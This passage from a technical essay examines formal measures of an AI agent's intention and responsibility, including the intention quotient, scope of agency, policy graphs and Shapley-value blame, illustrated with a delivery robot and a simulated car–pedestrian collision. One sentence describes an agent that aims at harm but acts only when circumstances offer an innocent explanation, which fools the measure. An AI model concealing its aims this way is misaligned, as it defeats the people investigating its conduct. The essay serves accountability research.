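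Adding a lead-up state with little scope lowers the average. Suppose the robot starts in a depot, and a dispatcher sends it to the room with the vase with probability 0.1 and to an empty room otherwise. The scope in the depot is 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.07. For the trace from the depot to the broken vase, the average is (0.07 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 4, or about 0.34. The intention quotients barely change, because the depot has little weight. The robot that goes near and fast still scores 1, and the score of the one that goes near and slow rises from 0.077 to 0.080.

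A short argument shows when to expect such dilution. Suppose the comparison class contains all policies. Whatever the agent does in a state s outside T, the average of P_max over the next states cannot exceed P_max(s), or s would have a better policy than its best one. For the same reason, the average of P_min over the next states cannot be lower than P_min(s). Subtracting one from the other gives

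Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) · σ(s′) ≤ σ(s).

The scope therefore never rises on average from one step to the next. It rises along an actual trace only when a chance event gives the agent more influence than it could have expected, as when the dispatcher picks the room with the vase or a pedestrian steps into the road. Lead-up states from before such an event lower the average. Accidents often involve such events, so the choice of starting point could decide many cases.

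The average scope can also depend on how the analyst counts repeated states. If the robot waits in the depot for ten steps and the model does not record the time, those steps are ten visits to the same state. The average scope is then 2.0 / 13, or about 0.15, if each visit counts, but stays at 0.34 if each distinct state counts once. The 2023 paper defines the average for traces, whereas the thesis defines it for sets of states, which suggests counting each state once.

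A fixed threshold for the scope also rules out events that are unlikely under every policy. Since the scope cannot exceed P_max, a marksman whose best chance of hitting a distant person is 0.3 has a scope of at most 0.3. If he shoots and hits, his quotient may be 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is still "not enough evidence". Yet he raised the chance of a hit from 0 to 0.3, and most people would need no further evidence of his intention. Cano Córdoba and colleagues respond to a small scope by examining similar scenarios in which the agent has more influence, such as a shot from closer range. A lower threshold could also allow a finding of intention, but it would admit cases in which the choice of policy moves the probability only from 0.6 to 0.9.

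### Present and later actions

The robots with the policies "near, fast" and "near, slow" both go near in s0, but their quotients in that state are 1 and 0.143. The quotient at a state depends on everything the policy would do from that state onwards, not just the next action. A low quotient in s0 therefore does not mean that going near was harmless, since going near raises the lowest achievable probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and the highest from 0.1 to 0.8.

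As a result, the average over a trace counts some decisions more than once. The choice between fast and slow affects the values in both s0 and s1, while the choice between near and wide affects only the value in s0. On a longer trace, a late decision can influence the quotient of every earlier state. This may be appropriate if the late decision is the one that mattered, but the weights were meant to reflect the agent's influence in each state, and they do not separate one decision from another.

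The quotient also reflects what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose a car would accelerate if a pedestrian stepped to the left and brake if the pedestrian stepped to the right. The pedestrian steps right, the car brakes, and the two collide anyway. The car's quotient before the pedestrian moved still reflects that it would have accelerated if the pedestrian had stepped left. An investigator may well want to know this, but the quotient then measures the policy as a whole as much as the car's conduct in the accident.

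The shortfall at a state, P_max − P_π, already takes later actions into account, so it cannot change freely along a trace. When the comparison class contains all policies, the shortfall in s is at least the average shortfall in the next states. An agent that is 0.05 below the maximum in s can therefore be at most 0.1 below it in a next state that has probability ½.

This limits how to read an illustration in the thesis, in which an invented agent stays close to the maximum in most states of a trace, especially those of high scope, and moves close to the minimum in the last one. Cano Córdoba comments that the final state is "too little and too late to exonerate the agent". If the agent is a driver who aims at a pedestrian and finally brakes, a fixed policy contains that braking from the beginning, so it is not a change of heart. Had the braking been likely to prevent the collision, the earlier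 values would have been low as well. The pattern can occur only if the last state was improbable or the agent had little influence left by then.

### Raw probabilities in policy graphs

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents another measure of intention, which uses the agent's reach probability without comparing it to P_max and P_min. The researchers start from recordings of an agent whose program they cannot inspect. They translate each recorded situation into a short description, such as "holding an onion, pot empty". For each description, they count how often the agent takes each action and how often each possible next situation follows. The result is a policy graph, whose nodes are the descriptions and whose edges carry the estimated probabilities.

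An observer then proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire there. For serving soup in a cooking game, S_d contains the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and a_d is the action of handing it over. The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p),

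where p ranges over the paths from s to a state in S_d that do not fulfil the desire on the way. The program computes this backwards from S_d and ignores contributions below a small cut-off, usually 0.0001. The observer attributes an intention to the agent wherever I_d(s) reaches a *commitment threshold* C. A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour but produces more attributions that turn out wrong.

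Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, tested the method with C = 0.5 on pairs of agents that cook and serve onion soup together. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. In one state, an agent holding a dish stood in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention value for serving was 0.505. The value was limited because the agent's partner was near the dishes and often picked one up too, and the agent then tended to let the partner serve.

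If the agent can either avoid the event or bring it about with certainty, so that P_min is 0 and P_max is 1, the intention quotient equals the raw probability. The two measures differ when the environment makes the event likely or unlikely whatever the agent does. Suppose the floor around the vase is so uneven that the most careful route breaks it with probability 0.5, while the most careless route is certain to break it. A robot that breaks it with probability 0.55 is above the commitment threshold, so under the policy-graph approach it counts as intending to break the vase. Its intention quotient is (0.55 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, which counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour in that state. The quotient is the better measure here because the robot avoids nearly all the avoidable risk.

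With a sturdy vase, the two methods disagree in the opposite direction. If the robot's probability of breaking the vase can range only from 0.01 to 0.08, a robot that reaches 0.08 has a quotient of 1, but the policy graph attributes no intention to it. A similar situation arose in one kitchen in the cooking experiments, where an agent depended on its partner to pass it onions and spent 80% of the time waiting for them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues conclude that no intentional behaviour can exist while the agent lacks the means to fulfil a desire. The probability alone cannot distinguish an idle agent from one that is doing all it can with an unhelpful partner. The quotient could, as long as the agent's choices had some effect on the outcome.

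The raw probability can also be high because of how the desire is defined. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about twenty seconds each. Under their definition, a car fulfils the desire to keep its lane if it goes straight, accelerates or brakes while moving forward in its lane. Almost any sensible driver does one of these things, so a high probability does little to distinguish this car from others. If the comparison class contained only sensible drivers, P_min would be high too, and the scope would be small.

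Both measures depend on a good description of the states. Montese and colleagues use recordings that do not include the colour of traffic lights, so they assume that every light is red. A car that stops at red lights and drives through green ones would then appear to stop at random. The same error would distort its quotient for stopping, because P_max would refer to a policy that stops at every light.

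Policy graphs do offer a way to examine a single action. To explain why an agent took action a in state s, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate the expected change in the intention value:

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s).

For the agent with the dish, picking up the soup raises the intention value for serving by 0.08. For the robot that tosses a coin in s1, going fast raises the probability of a broken vase by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and going slow lowers it by the same amount. But if the agent always takes the same action in a state, the change is zero, because I_d(s) is already the average of the values that follow that action. The measure compares an action with what the agent usually does, so it cannot detect an aim the agent always pursues. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also calculate the probability that the action leads to a state with a higher value, which can be positive even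 when the agent always takes the same action.

The intention value is well suited to prediction, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot it in real time to show observers what an agent is likely to do next. It also requires much less information than the quotient, because a policy graph needs only recordings, whereas P_max and P_min depend on the consequences of actions the agent may never have taken. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reason about a course of action absent from the recordings. They suggest that someone with access to the environment could fill the gaps by trying out the missing actions, which would have to be done in a simulator if the case involved a car that had hit a pedestrian.

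## Which alternative policies the agent is compared with

The intention quotient and the scope of agency both depend on the comparison class, the set of policies from which the analyst takes P_max and P_min. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow any set of policies, and suggest that an analyst might admit only those with certain "fairness or progress properties". In the collision case, they exclude policies that make the car unreasonably slow, such as stopping when no other road user is nearby, because comparing the agent with unrealistic policies would be unfair.

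### What one could reasonably expect

Suppose people often cross an icy street without looking. Over the course of a trip, a careful driver hits someone with probability 0.3, a reckless driver with probability 0.9, and a car that never moves with probability 0. If the class leaves out the stationary car, P_min is 0.3 and the careful driver's quotient is 0, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Adding the stationary car lowers P_min to 0 and raises the quotient to 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. This is above the lower threshold of 0.25, so the careful driver no longer shows evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

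Leaving out the policy of staying parked seems right on an ordinary day, because people buy cars to travel. During an official warning to stay off the roads, staying parked may be what one would expect. The model is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot choose the class of policies from the model alone and has to judge what could reasonably be expected of the agent.

The delivery robot example shows how much the quotients depend on this judgement. The table gives quotients over s0 and s1, the two states where the robot has a choice. "Ram" is an extra action in s1 that is certain to break the vase, and "stay" is an extra action in s0 that leaves the parcel undelivered and the vase intact.

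| Comparison class | near, fast | near, coin toss | near, slow | Average scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original options | 1 | 0.538 | 0.077 | 0.65 |
| with "ram" | 0.765 | 0.412 | 0.059 | 0.85 |
| with "stay" | 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.70 |
| without "wide" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

Adding "ram" lowers the quotient of the robot that goes near and fast from 1 to (0.7 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.765, just above the upper threshold of 0.75. Removing "wide" lowers the quotient of the robot that goes near and slow from 0.077 to 0, because no remaining policy is safer.

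Adding policies to the class cannot lower P_max or raise P_min, so the scope cannot shrink. The quotient can rise or fall, because more dangerous alternatives lower it and safer ones raise it. A manufacturer whose car has hit someone would therefore benefit from a class with many dangerous policies and few cautious ones. In the extreme case, the analyst accepts that "wide" and "slow" both take too long to be reasonable, which leaves only "near, fast". The scope is then 0, and no verdict is possible.

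But a more dangerous alternative can also count against the agent, because it increases the scope. If the average includes the final state, in which the vase is already broken, the original options give an average scope of 0.433, which is below the threshold of 0.5 needed for a verdict. Adding "ram" raises the average to 1.7 / 3, or about 0.567, even though the robot never takes that action. The robot that goes near and fast then shows evidence of intentional behaviour.

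### Limits on a restricted class

The class of comparison policies has to include the agent's own policy. Suppose the analyst excludes "fast" as unreasonable, but the robot goes near and fast anyway. In s0, P_max is now 0.2 and P_min is 0.1, so the quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 7. In s1, the formula divides by zero. The 2023 paper does not state the requirement, but Cano Córdoba adds it in his thesis.

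Meeting the requirement is not enough to make the comparison sensible. Suppose the analyst admits only "wide" and "near, slow" as reasonable, and then adds the policy of the robot that tosses a coin to choose its speed. Of these policies, the coin-tossing robot's is the most likely to break the vase, so its quotient is 1. Any agent more dangerous than every reasonable policy would also get 1, even if it was merely careless. P_max is supposed to show what an agent aiming at the event would achieve, so the class has to include unreasonable policies too.

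Reasonable expectations therefore matter mainly for P_min. Cano Córdoba uses one class of policies for both extremes, but an analyst could take P_min over the policies one could reasonably expect and P_max over every policy the agent could have followed. An agent safer than every reasonable policy would then have a negative quotient, which the analyst could treat as 0.

Another option is to keep costly alternatives but give them less weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome, relative to an alternative a′, as

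δ · (N − max(C(a′) − C(a), 0)) / N,

where δ is the amount by which a′ would have lowered the probability of the outcome, C gives the cost of each action, and N determines how much costs matter. A larger N gives them less weight. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose that going slow takes the robot 2 minutes longer than going near and fast, going wide takes 6 minutes longer, and failing to deliver is as bad as losing 20 minutes. With N = 20, the values for going near and fast are 0.6 · 18/20 = 0.54 relative to going slow, 0.7 · 14/20 = 0.49 relative to going wide, and 0.8 · 0 = 0 relative to staying put. The robot's degree of blameworthiness is the largest of these, 0.54. Staying put is the safest option, but it doesn't affect the result, so nobody has to exclude it. The analyst still has to choose the losses and N. With N = 100, going wide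 gives the largest value, about 0.66. The measure also has no counterpart to P_max, so it shows how much risk the robot could have avoided at an acceptable loss, but not whether it was aiming at the vase.

A third approach excuses some choices that look wrong only in hindsight. Suppose a driver swerves left to avoid a pedestrian, who unexpectedly steps the same way. Swerving right would have prevented the collision, but it would have caused one if the pedestrian had stepped right. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) attributes *passive responsibility* to an agent that could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently. This responsibility is *inexcusable* only if the better choice *dominates* the actual one, meaning that it avoids the outcome for every behaviour of the environment where the actual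 choice avoids it, and for at least one more. Swerving right does not dominate swerving left, so the driver has an excuse.

However, dominance ignores the drawbacks of an alternative policy. A car that never moves avoids hitting pedestrians whatever they do, so its policy dominates every driving policy that might hit one. De Giacomo and colleagues' condition therefore still allows comparison with the stationary car, although it excludes alternatives that look better only in hindsight.

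### Classes that standard algorithms can handle

The easiest restriction to compute is a list of allowed actions for each state. The analyst deletes the other actions from the MDP and runs the usual algorithms on the smaller MDP. The traffic study's rule that a car may stop only if a pedestrian is within 15 metres can be written this way. Everything that holds for the class of all policies also holds for the restricted class, because the restricted class contains all policies of the smaller MDP.

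An arbitrary set of policies is harder to handle, because what a policy may do in one state can depend on what it does in another. Suppose the set contains only "wide, fast" and "near, slow". All four actions occur in it, so an algorithm that works state by state would combine "near" with "fast" and compute a P_max of 0.8 from s0. The correct value is 0.2, because no policy in the set takes both actions.

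The quotient also becomes hard to interpret. The policy "near, slow" has the highest reach probability in the class from s0 (0.2 against 0.1) but the lowest from s1 (0.2 against 0.8). Its quotient is therefore 1 in s0 and 0 in s1, although the policy is the same. Neither policy attains the maximum in every state, so under the perfect-information definition an agent following either one could not intend to break the vase.

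Progress requirements often apply to a policy as a whole. Suppose delivery takes 10 minutes by the wide route, 8 if the robot goes near and slow, and 4 if it goes near and fast, and the class contains every policy that needs at most 6 minutes on average. The only deterministic policy that qualifies is "near, fast", which breaks the vase with probability 0.8. A robot that goes near and tosses a fair coin to choose its speed also averages 6 minutes, but it breaks the vase with probability 0.5. No other mixture that meets the limit does better, so P_min from s0 is 0.5. Randomising therefore widens the range here, which it never does when the class contains all policies. The coin-tossing robot's quotient in s0 is 0, because it is as careful as the time limit allows. Linear programming can still find the extremes under limits on averages.

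Restricting the class to policies based only on the agent's observations can change the results even more. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) gives a small example in which a policy based on the true state is certain to reach the target, while the best memoryless policy based on observations reaches it with probability 37/64, or about 0.58. Suppose an agent follows this memoryless policy, and both classes also contain a policy that never reaches the target. The agent's quotient is then about 0.58 against all policies, but 1 against memoryless policies based on the same observations.

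Comparing the agent with policies that have the same sensors seems fairer if it could not see behind a truck. But this comparison takes the sensors as given, so it cannot show that the manufacturer should have fitted better ones. It is also hard to compute. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), even for memoryless policies, calculating with exact probabilities is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that problem.

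### Other agents as part of the environment

The comparison class contains alternatives for one agent only, because everyone else's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) uses a multi-agent MDP, in which the next state depends on the actions of all agents and each agent has its own policy. With two agents, fixing the second agent's policy π_2 and averaging over its actions gives an ordinary MDP for the first:

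P(s′ | s, a_1) = Σ_a_2 π_2(a_2 | s) · P(s′ | s, a_1, a_2).

Cano Córdoba defended the single-agent model by arguing that, given accurate probabilities, other people's decisions look like chance to the agent. This argument holds for reactions to what the agent visibly does. For example, a pedestrian who jumps back when a car accelerates is reacting to the state, and π_2 can include this reaction.

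The probabilities must also be accurate for situations that did not occur, since P_max and P_min depend on how the pedestrian would have reacted to other driving. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that many strategies of the environment may be consistent with what happened. An analyst could estimate a typical pedestrian's reactions from data, but would seldom know how the person in the accident would have reacted.

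The defence fails if other people respond to the agent's policy itself. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and other work on causal models of games distinguish two ways of changing a policy. A *post-policy* intervention takes place after the other agents have chosen their policies, so they cannot adapt to it. In a *pre-policy* intervention, they learn of the change before choosing and may adapt. The intention quotient uses post-policy comparisons, because it varies the agent's policy while holding π_2 fixed.

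In an invented example, pedestrians step in front of a certain make of car with probability 0.5, because they expect it to brake. Cars of this make are inattentive and hit 16% of those who step out, so the probability of a collision is 0.08. A careful car would hit nobody. A car that accelerates at pedestrians would hit 90% of them, so the probability would be 0.45 if people behaved as before. If the class contains these three policies, the inattentive car's quotient is 0.08 / 0.45, or about 0.18, which is below the lower threshold of 0.25. But if people knew that a make accelerated at them, perhaps only 10% would step out, and the probability of a collision would be 0.09. The inattentive car's quotient would then be 0.08 / 0.09, or about 0.89, which is above the upper threshold of 0.75. The first quotient suggests that the collisions are unintentional and the second that they are intentional,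 although with a scope threshold of 0.5 neither comparison would support a verdict, since the scope is 0.45 in the first and 0.09 in the second.

For a single accident, the post-policy comparison is better. The pedestrian stepped out without knowing the car's policy, and the pre-policy comparison gives a higher quotient only because a car known to try to kill pedestrians would scare them away. The pre-policy comparison is more relevant to the effects of selling thousands of such cars, since people would learn how they drive. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) presents a model that can handle both comparisons. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to changes that only some agents know about, which would cover a street where residents know how the cars drive and visitors do not.

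### Events that several agents cause together

Suppose two robots carry a table past the vase. The vase is safe if both keep left, breaks with probability 0.8 if both keep right, and breaks with probability 0.9 if they move apart, because the table tips over. Both keep right. Neither robot could lower the probability by changing only its own action, because moving left alone would raise it to 0.9. Each robot therefore has a quotient of 0 and a scope of only 0.1. But if the analyst treats the pair as one agent that chooses both actions, P_min is 0, P_max is 0.9, and the quotient is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

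In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) identify the same problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which misses cases in which a group could easily have avoided an outcome by coordinating. They first define blameworthiness for groups and then divide it among the members with the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory. If the members join the group one at a time, each member's share is the average difference that its arrival makes to the group's blameworthiness, over all possible orders of joining. Friedenberg and Halpern show that this is the only rule with a certain set of desirable properties.

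Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to games in which agents act simultaneously and chance affects the result. For each coalition A, they calculate v(A), the probability of the outcome if the members of A keep their actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value under v.

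In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. There are four coalitions:

- If both keep their strategies, the crash is certain, so v = 1.
- If only car 1 does, car 2 brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6, so v = 0.6.
- If only car 2 does, car 1 brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2, so v = 0.2.
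- If neither does, both brake and the crash happens only if both fail to stop, so v = 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12.

Car 1's degree of responsibility is ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, the difference between the actual probability of a crash and the lowest probability the cars could have achieved together.

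The second term in each sum contains the numerator of the intention quotient. For car 1, P_π − P_min is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when car 2's behaviour is fixed. Dividing this by the scope, also 0.8, gives an intention quotient of 1. Car 2's quotient is 0.4 / 0.4, also 1. Both cars did as much as possible to bring about the crash, but car 2 had less influence over it. With a scope threshold of 0.5, an analyst looking only at the moment of choice would find evidence of intentional behaviour in car 1 but not enough in car 2, although both did the same thing.

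Mu and Najib's method also gives a sensible result for the robots with the table. The probability of breaking the vase is 0.8 if at least one robot keeps its strategy, and 0 if both are free to change. Each robot's share is therefore ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0 = 0.4, whereas under the single-agent comparison neither could have done better.

The calculation uses the same tools as the intention quotient, because fixing a coalition's strategies leaves an MDP in which the other agents jointly minimise the probability of the outcome. Mu and Najib show that each minimum can be computed in polynomial time. But the number of coalitions doubles with each additional agent, and there are about a million with 20 agents.

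An agent's share of responsibility does not measure whether it aims at the outcome. If ten robots each do something certain to break the vase, each gets a share of 0.1. With a hundred robots each would get 0.01, even though every one of them may be aiming to break it. The intention quotient cannot be used to detect that aim either, because no single robot can change the outcome and each has a scope of 0. Treating the robots as one agent gives a quotient and a scope of 1, but both values would be the same if the robots had never noticed one another. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions to future work, along with cases in which a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

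## Counterfactual scenarios and the traffic-collision study

Changing the comparison class changes what the agent could have done in the circumstances of the accident. An investigator may also want to know what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat on their poster as a separate counterfactual question. To find out what the agent could have done, the analyst uses model checking to compute the best and worst policies for the situation that arose. To find out what it would have done in other circumstances, the analyst keeps the agent's policy, changes the situation, and recalculates the intention quotient and the scope of agency.

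Considering how an agent would act in other circumstances is most informative when it had little influence over the accident. Suppose the vase stood on a wobbly stand when it broke, so that in s1 going slow would break it with probability 0.75 and going fast with probability 0.85. The robot went fast, so its quotient in s1 is 1, but the scope is only 0.1. On a firm stand the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, as before, and the scope is 0.6. The robot might always go fast, or it might go fast only when the stand wobbles, because speed then makes little difference. Both policies produce the same action on the wobbly stand, but on a firm stand the first has a quotient of 1 and the second a quotient of 0.

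Suppose the analyst considers the accident along with four added scenarios with firm stands, and looks only at s1. The average scope is then (0.1 + 4 · 0.6) / 5 = 0.5, which just meets the threshold. The robot that always goes fast has a scope-weighted quotient of 1, which is evidence of intentional behaviour. The other robot has a quotient of 0.1 / 2.5 = 0.04, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

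This reasoning depends on the agent having the same aim in all these situations. A robot that wanted to break the vase without arousing suspicion might go fast only when people could blame a wobbly stand, and it would also score 0.04.

### The evidence loop

Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the second question into a loop that runs until there is enough evidence for a verdict:

1. The analyst calculates the scope and the quotient for the original trace. If they meet the thresholds for a verdict, the loop ends.
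2. Otherwise, the analyst generates N counterfactual scenarios, which are traces close to the original one. N is fixed in advance.
3. The analyst adds them to a set T, which also contains the original trace, and calculates the average scope and the average quotient for the whole set.
4. If these averages pass the thresholds, the loop ends with a verdict. If not, it returns to step 2 and adds N more scenarios, until their number exceeds a limit chosen by the user. The result is then "not enough evidence".

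How to average the quotient in step 3 is not entirely clear. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the result "the average intention-quotient for the set of traces", which suggests that every trace counts equally. But Cano Córdoba writes in his thesis that the method aggregates the results from all states in the traces, and his definition for sets of states weights them by scope. For the robot that goes fast only on wobbly stands, equal weights would give 1/5 = 0.2 instead of 0.04. Both values are below the lower threshold of 0.25, but in a closer case the choice of weights could change the verdict.

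### Three ways to generate scenarios

The simplest way to generate counterfactual scenarios is to ask an expert. For the collision, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had driven slower, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or if the road conditions had been different. The expert or the analyst then translates each question into a trace of the MDP. This takes a lot of work, so they also propose two automatic methods.

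One of these uses the variables that make up a state. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba divides them into *integral* variables, which describe the course of events, and *peripheral* variables, which describe the surroundings and stay constant throughout the trace. (The 2023 paper uses the two labels the other way round.) In the collision case, the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian are integral, while the slipperiness of the road and the position of the parked truck are peripheral. For each peripheral variable, the analyst chooses how far it may move from its original value. A new trace then has to meet three conditions:

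- It has the same sequence of integral values as the original trace.
- Its peripheral values are constant and within the chosen ranges.
- It is valid and ends in the target set.

The result is the same sequence of movements in a slightly different world. Speed is an integral variable, so this method cannot be used to answer the expert's question about a slower car.

The other automatic method needs a measure of distance between states. A new trace must have the same length as the original, and each of its states must lie within a distance η of the corresponding original state. The new trace must also be valid and end in the event, although the printed formula applies the condition about the event to the original trace, which already meets it. If the analyst has no natural measure of distance, they can calculate *bisimulation distances* from the MDP itself. Under these distances, two states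 are close if the available actions have similar consequences in both. Cano Córdoba and colleagues warn that these distances take a lot of computation and that it is hard to explain to a user why two states are close.

### The street, the car and the pedestrian

The only published case study applies the method to an invented accident. A car drives along a street with a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks its view, and part of the road is slippery. A pedestrian starts to cross, and the car hits them.

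The model divides a 60-metre street into one-metre squares. The car can travel at 0 to 5 m/s (up to 18 km/h) and can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking lowers its speed by 1 or 2 m/s per step, accelerating raises it by 1 or 2 m/s, and coasting either keeps the speed or lowers it by 1 m/s. If each step lasts a second, a car at full speed on a dry road can always stop within 15 metres. This fits the comparison class, which allows a car to stop only if a pedestrian is within 15 metres. On the slippery stretch, braking and accelerating may have no effect.

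The pedestrian moves one metre in any direction or stands still. Their movements are random, but they tend to use the crosswalk and keep out of the car's way. A *hesitancy factor* controls how careful they are, though higher values mean less care, despite the name. A pedestrian with a factor of 0 never steps into the car's path, and one with a factor of 1 ignores the car.

Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as any state in which

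|x_p − x_c| ≤ 5 or |y_p − y_c| ≤ 5,

where (x_c, y_c) is the position of the car, (x_p, y_p) is that of the pedestrian, x is measured along the street and y across it. Taken literally, this would make nonsense of the study. A car in the middle of the road would "collide" with anyone on the roadway, even 50 metres ahead. Once the pedestrian had stepped onto the road, the car would have almost no influence left over the event. The "or" is almost certainly a misprint for "and".

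Even with "and", the definition is broad enough to include a car that has stopped four metres short of the crosswalk while somebody walks across in front of it. The event occurs whenever the car and pedestrian come within about five metres of each other, at any speed. A pedestrian can cause this by walking up to a stationary car, so P_min is probably higher, and the scope lower, than they would be for an actual impact.

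### From one trace to twenty-one

On the original trace, the car's quotient is 0.73 and the scope is 0.18. The quotient is just below the upper threshold of 0.75, but the scope is far below its threshold of 0.5, so there is not enough evidence. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then vary five peripheral values:

| Peripheral value | Original trace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
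| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness (1 means not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Hesitancy factor | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | yes | yes or no |

They add traces in batches of five. The results for sets of 6 to 21 traces are averages over five runs:

| Traces in the set | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
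| Scope of agency | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Time in seconds | – | 53 | 147 | 227 | 318 |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude from 21 traces that the car shows evidence of intending to hit the pedestrian. The quotient had been above 0.75 since the first batch, so the later batches were needed only to raise the scope. The scope narrowly passes, averaging 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, so some runs may have needed another batch.

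According to Cano Córdoba, the scope tends to be high if the road is dry, the pedestrian is careless and the truck is gone. A dry road gives the car more control, and a careless pedestrian leaves the outcome up to the car. The truck's effect is harder to understand because the policies behind P_max and P_min can normally react to a pedestrian behind the truck, so blocking the car's view should not by itself change either value. Cano Córdoba doesn't explain how the truck affects the transition probabilities.

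### Three drivers built by hand

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compare three driving agents on the same original trace. The car analysed so far is the first of them. The thesis describes how they were designed:

- The *hostile* driver is programmed to get to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arises.
- The *reckless* driver disregards the pedestrian's position. The poster adds that it drives as fast as possible.
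- The *cautious* driver is designed to drive safely.

| Driver | Traces used | Quotient | Scope | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional behaviour |
| reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | neither (not enough) |
| cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional behaviour |

The values for the hostile driver differ slightly from the 0.84 and 0.50 reported earlier for the same number of traces, presumably because they come from another sample. On the original trace, the three drivers are hard to tell apart with confidence because none of them could do much about the collision. Adding a single trace with a high scope can separate them clearly, as a chart in both versions of the study shows.

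For the reckless driver, the loop ran to its limit of 100 traces. The driver's quotient seems to settle at about 0.53, so more traces would not have helped. "Not enough evidence" is a misleading name for this result, because there is plenty of evidence about how the reckless driver behaves, and it places the driver about halfway between the thresholds. This does not settle whether such a quotient is a sign of negligence.

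The researchers had programmed the drivers, so they knew each driver's aim independently of the quotient. This makes the study a fair check that the method works as designed, and Cano Córdoba notes that the results match the agents' design. But the same team also built the street, the original trace and the measure, and chose the thresholds. One driver seeks a collision, one ignores the possibility and one avoids it, so any sensible measure of how dangerous they are would probably rank them in the same order. The study doesn't include a harder case, such as an incompetent driver that tries to hit people and usually misses.

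Cano Córdoba says that the experiment only showcases the method. For a more thorough validation, he suggests asking people how intentional different agents' behaviour seems and comparing their answers with the quotient. This would test whether the measure matches human judgement, but people may be wrong about an agent's aims. A more direct test would be to train agents on known rewards without telling the analyst which agent had which reward.

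### Traces the agent would never produce

A trace is valid as long as *some* action could lead from each state to the next, even if the agent would not take that action. Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s on the slippery stretch and its speed doesn't change. In a counterfactual scenario where that stretch is dry, braking would slow the car to 4 or 3 m/s, so a braking car could not have produced this trace. The trace is still valid because a coasting car might have kept its speed.

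Such a trace can therefore include states that the agent would have avoided. The delivery robot with the policy "wide, fast" is as safe as possible from s0, but if the analyst uses a trace that passes through s1, the calculation includes what the robot would do beside the vase. Its quotient for s0 and s1 is then (0 + 0.6) / 1.3, or about 0.46, which is no longer evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The same could happen with a car that has learned to slow down early, because it may never have been at full speed with a pedestrian three metres ahead, and its policy for that state may be little better than random.

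Such traces are still useful because they let the analyst compare the three drivers in the same states, even though the drivers would behave differently on a dry road with a clear view. Weighting by scope also limits the drawbacks of using these traces, since states in which a collision is almost unavoidable count for little.

Alternatively, the analyst could put the agent at the start of the changed scenario and record where its own policy takes it. The analyst would then have to drop the requirement that every trace end in the event, since a cautious driver would seldom hit anyone. That requirement seems odd in a method for studying how an agent would behave in different situations, because one informative result is that the accident would not have happened. In the traffic study, however, the requirement excludes no traces. The positions of the car and pedestrian are integral variables,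 so every new trace ends with the same positions as the original, and therefore in a collision.

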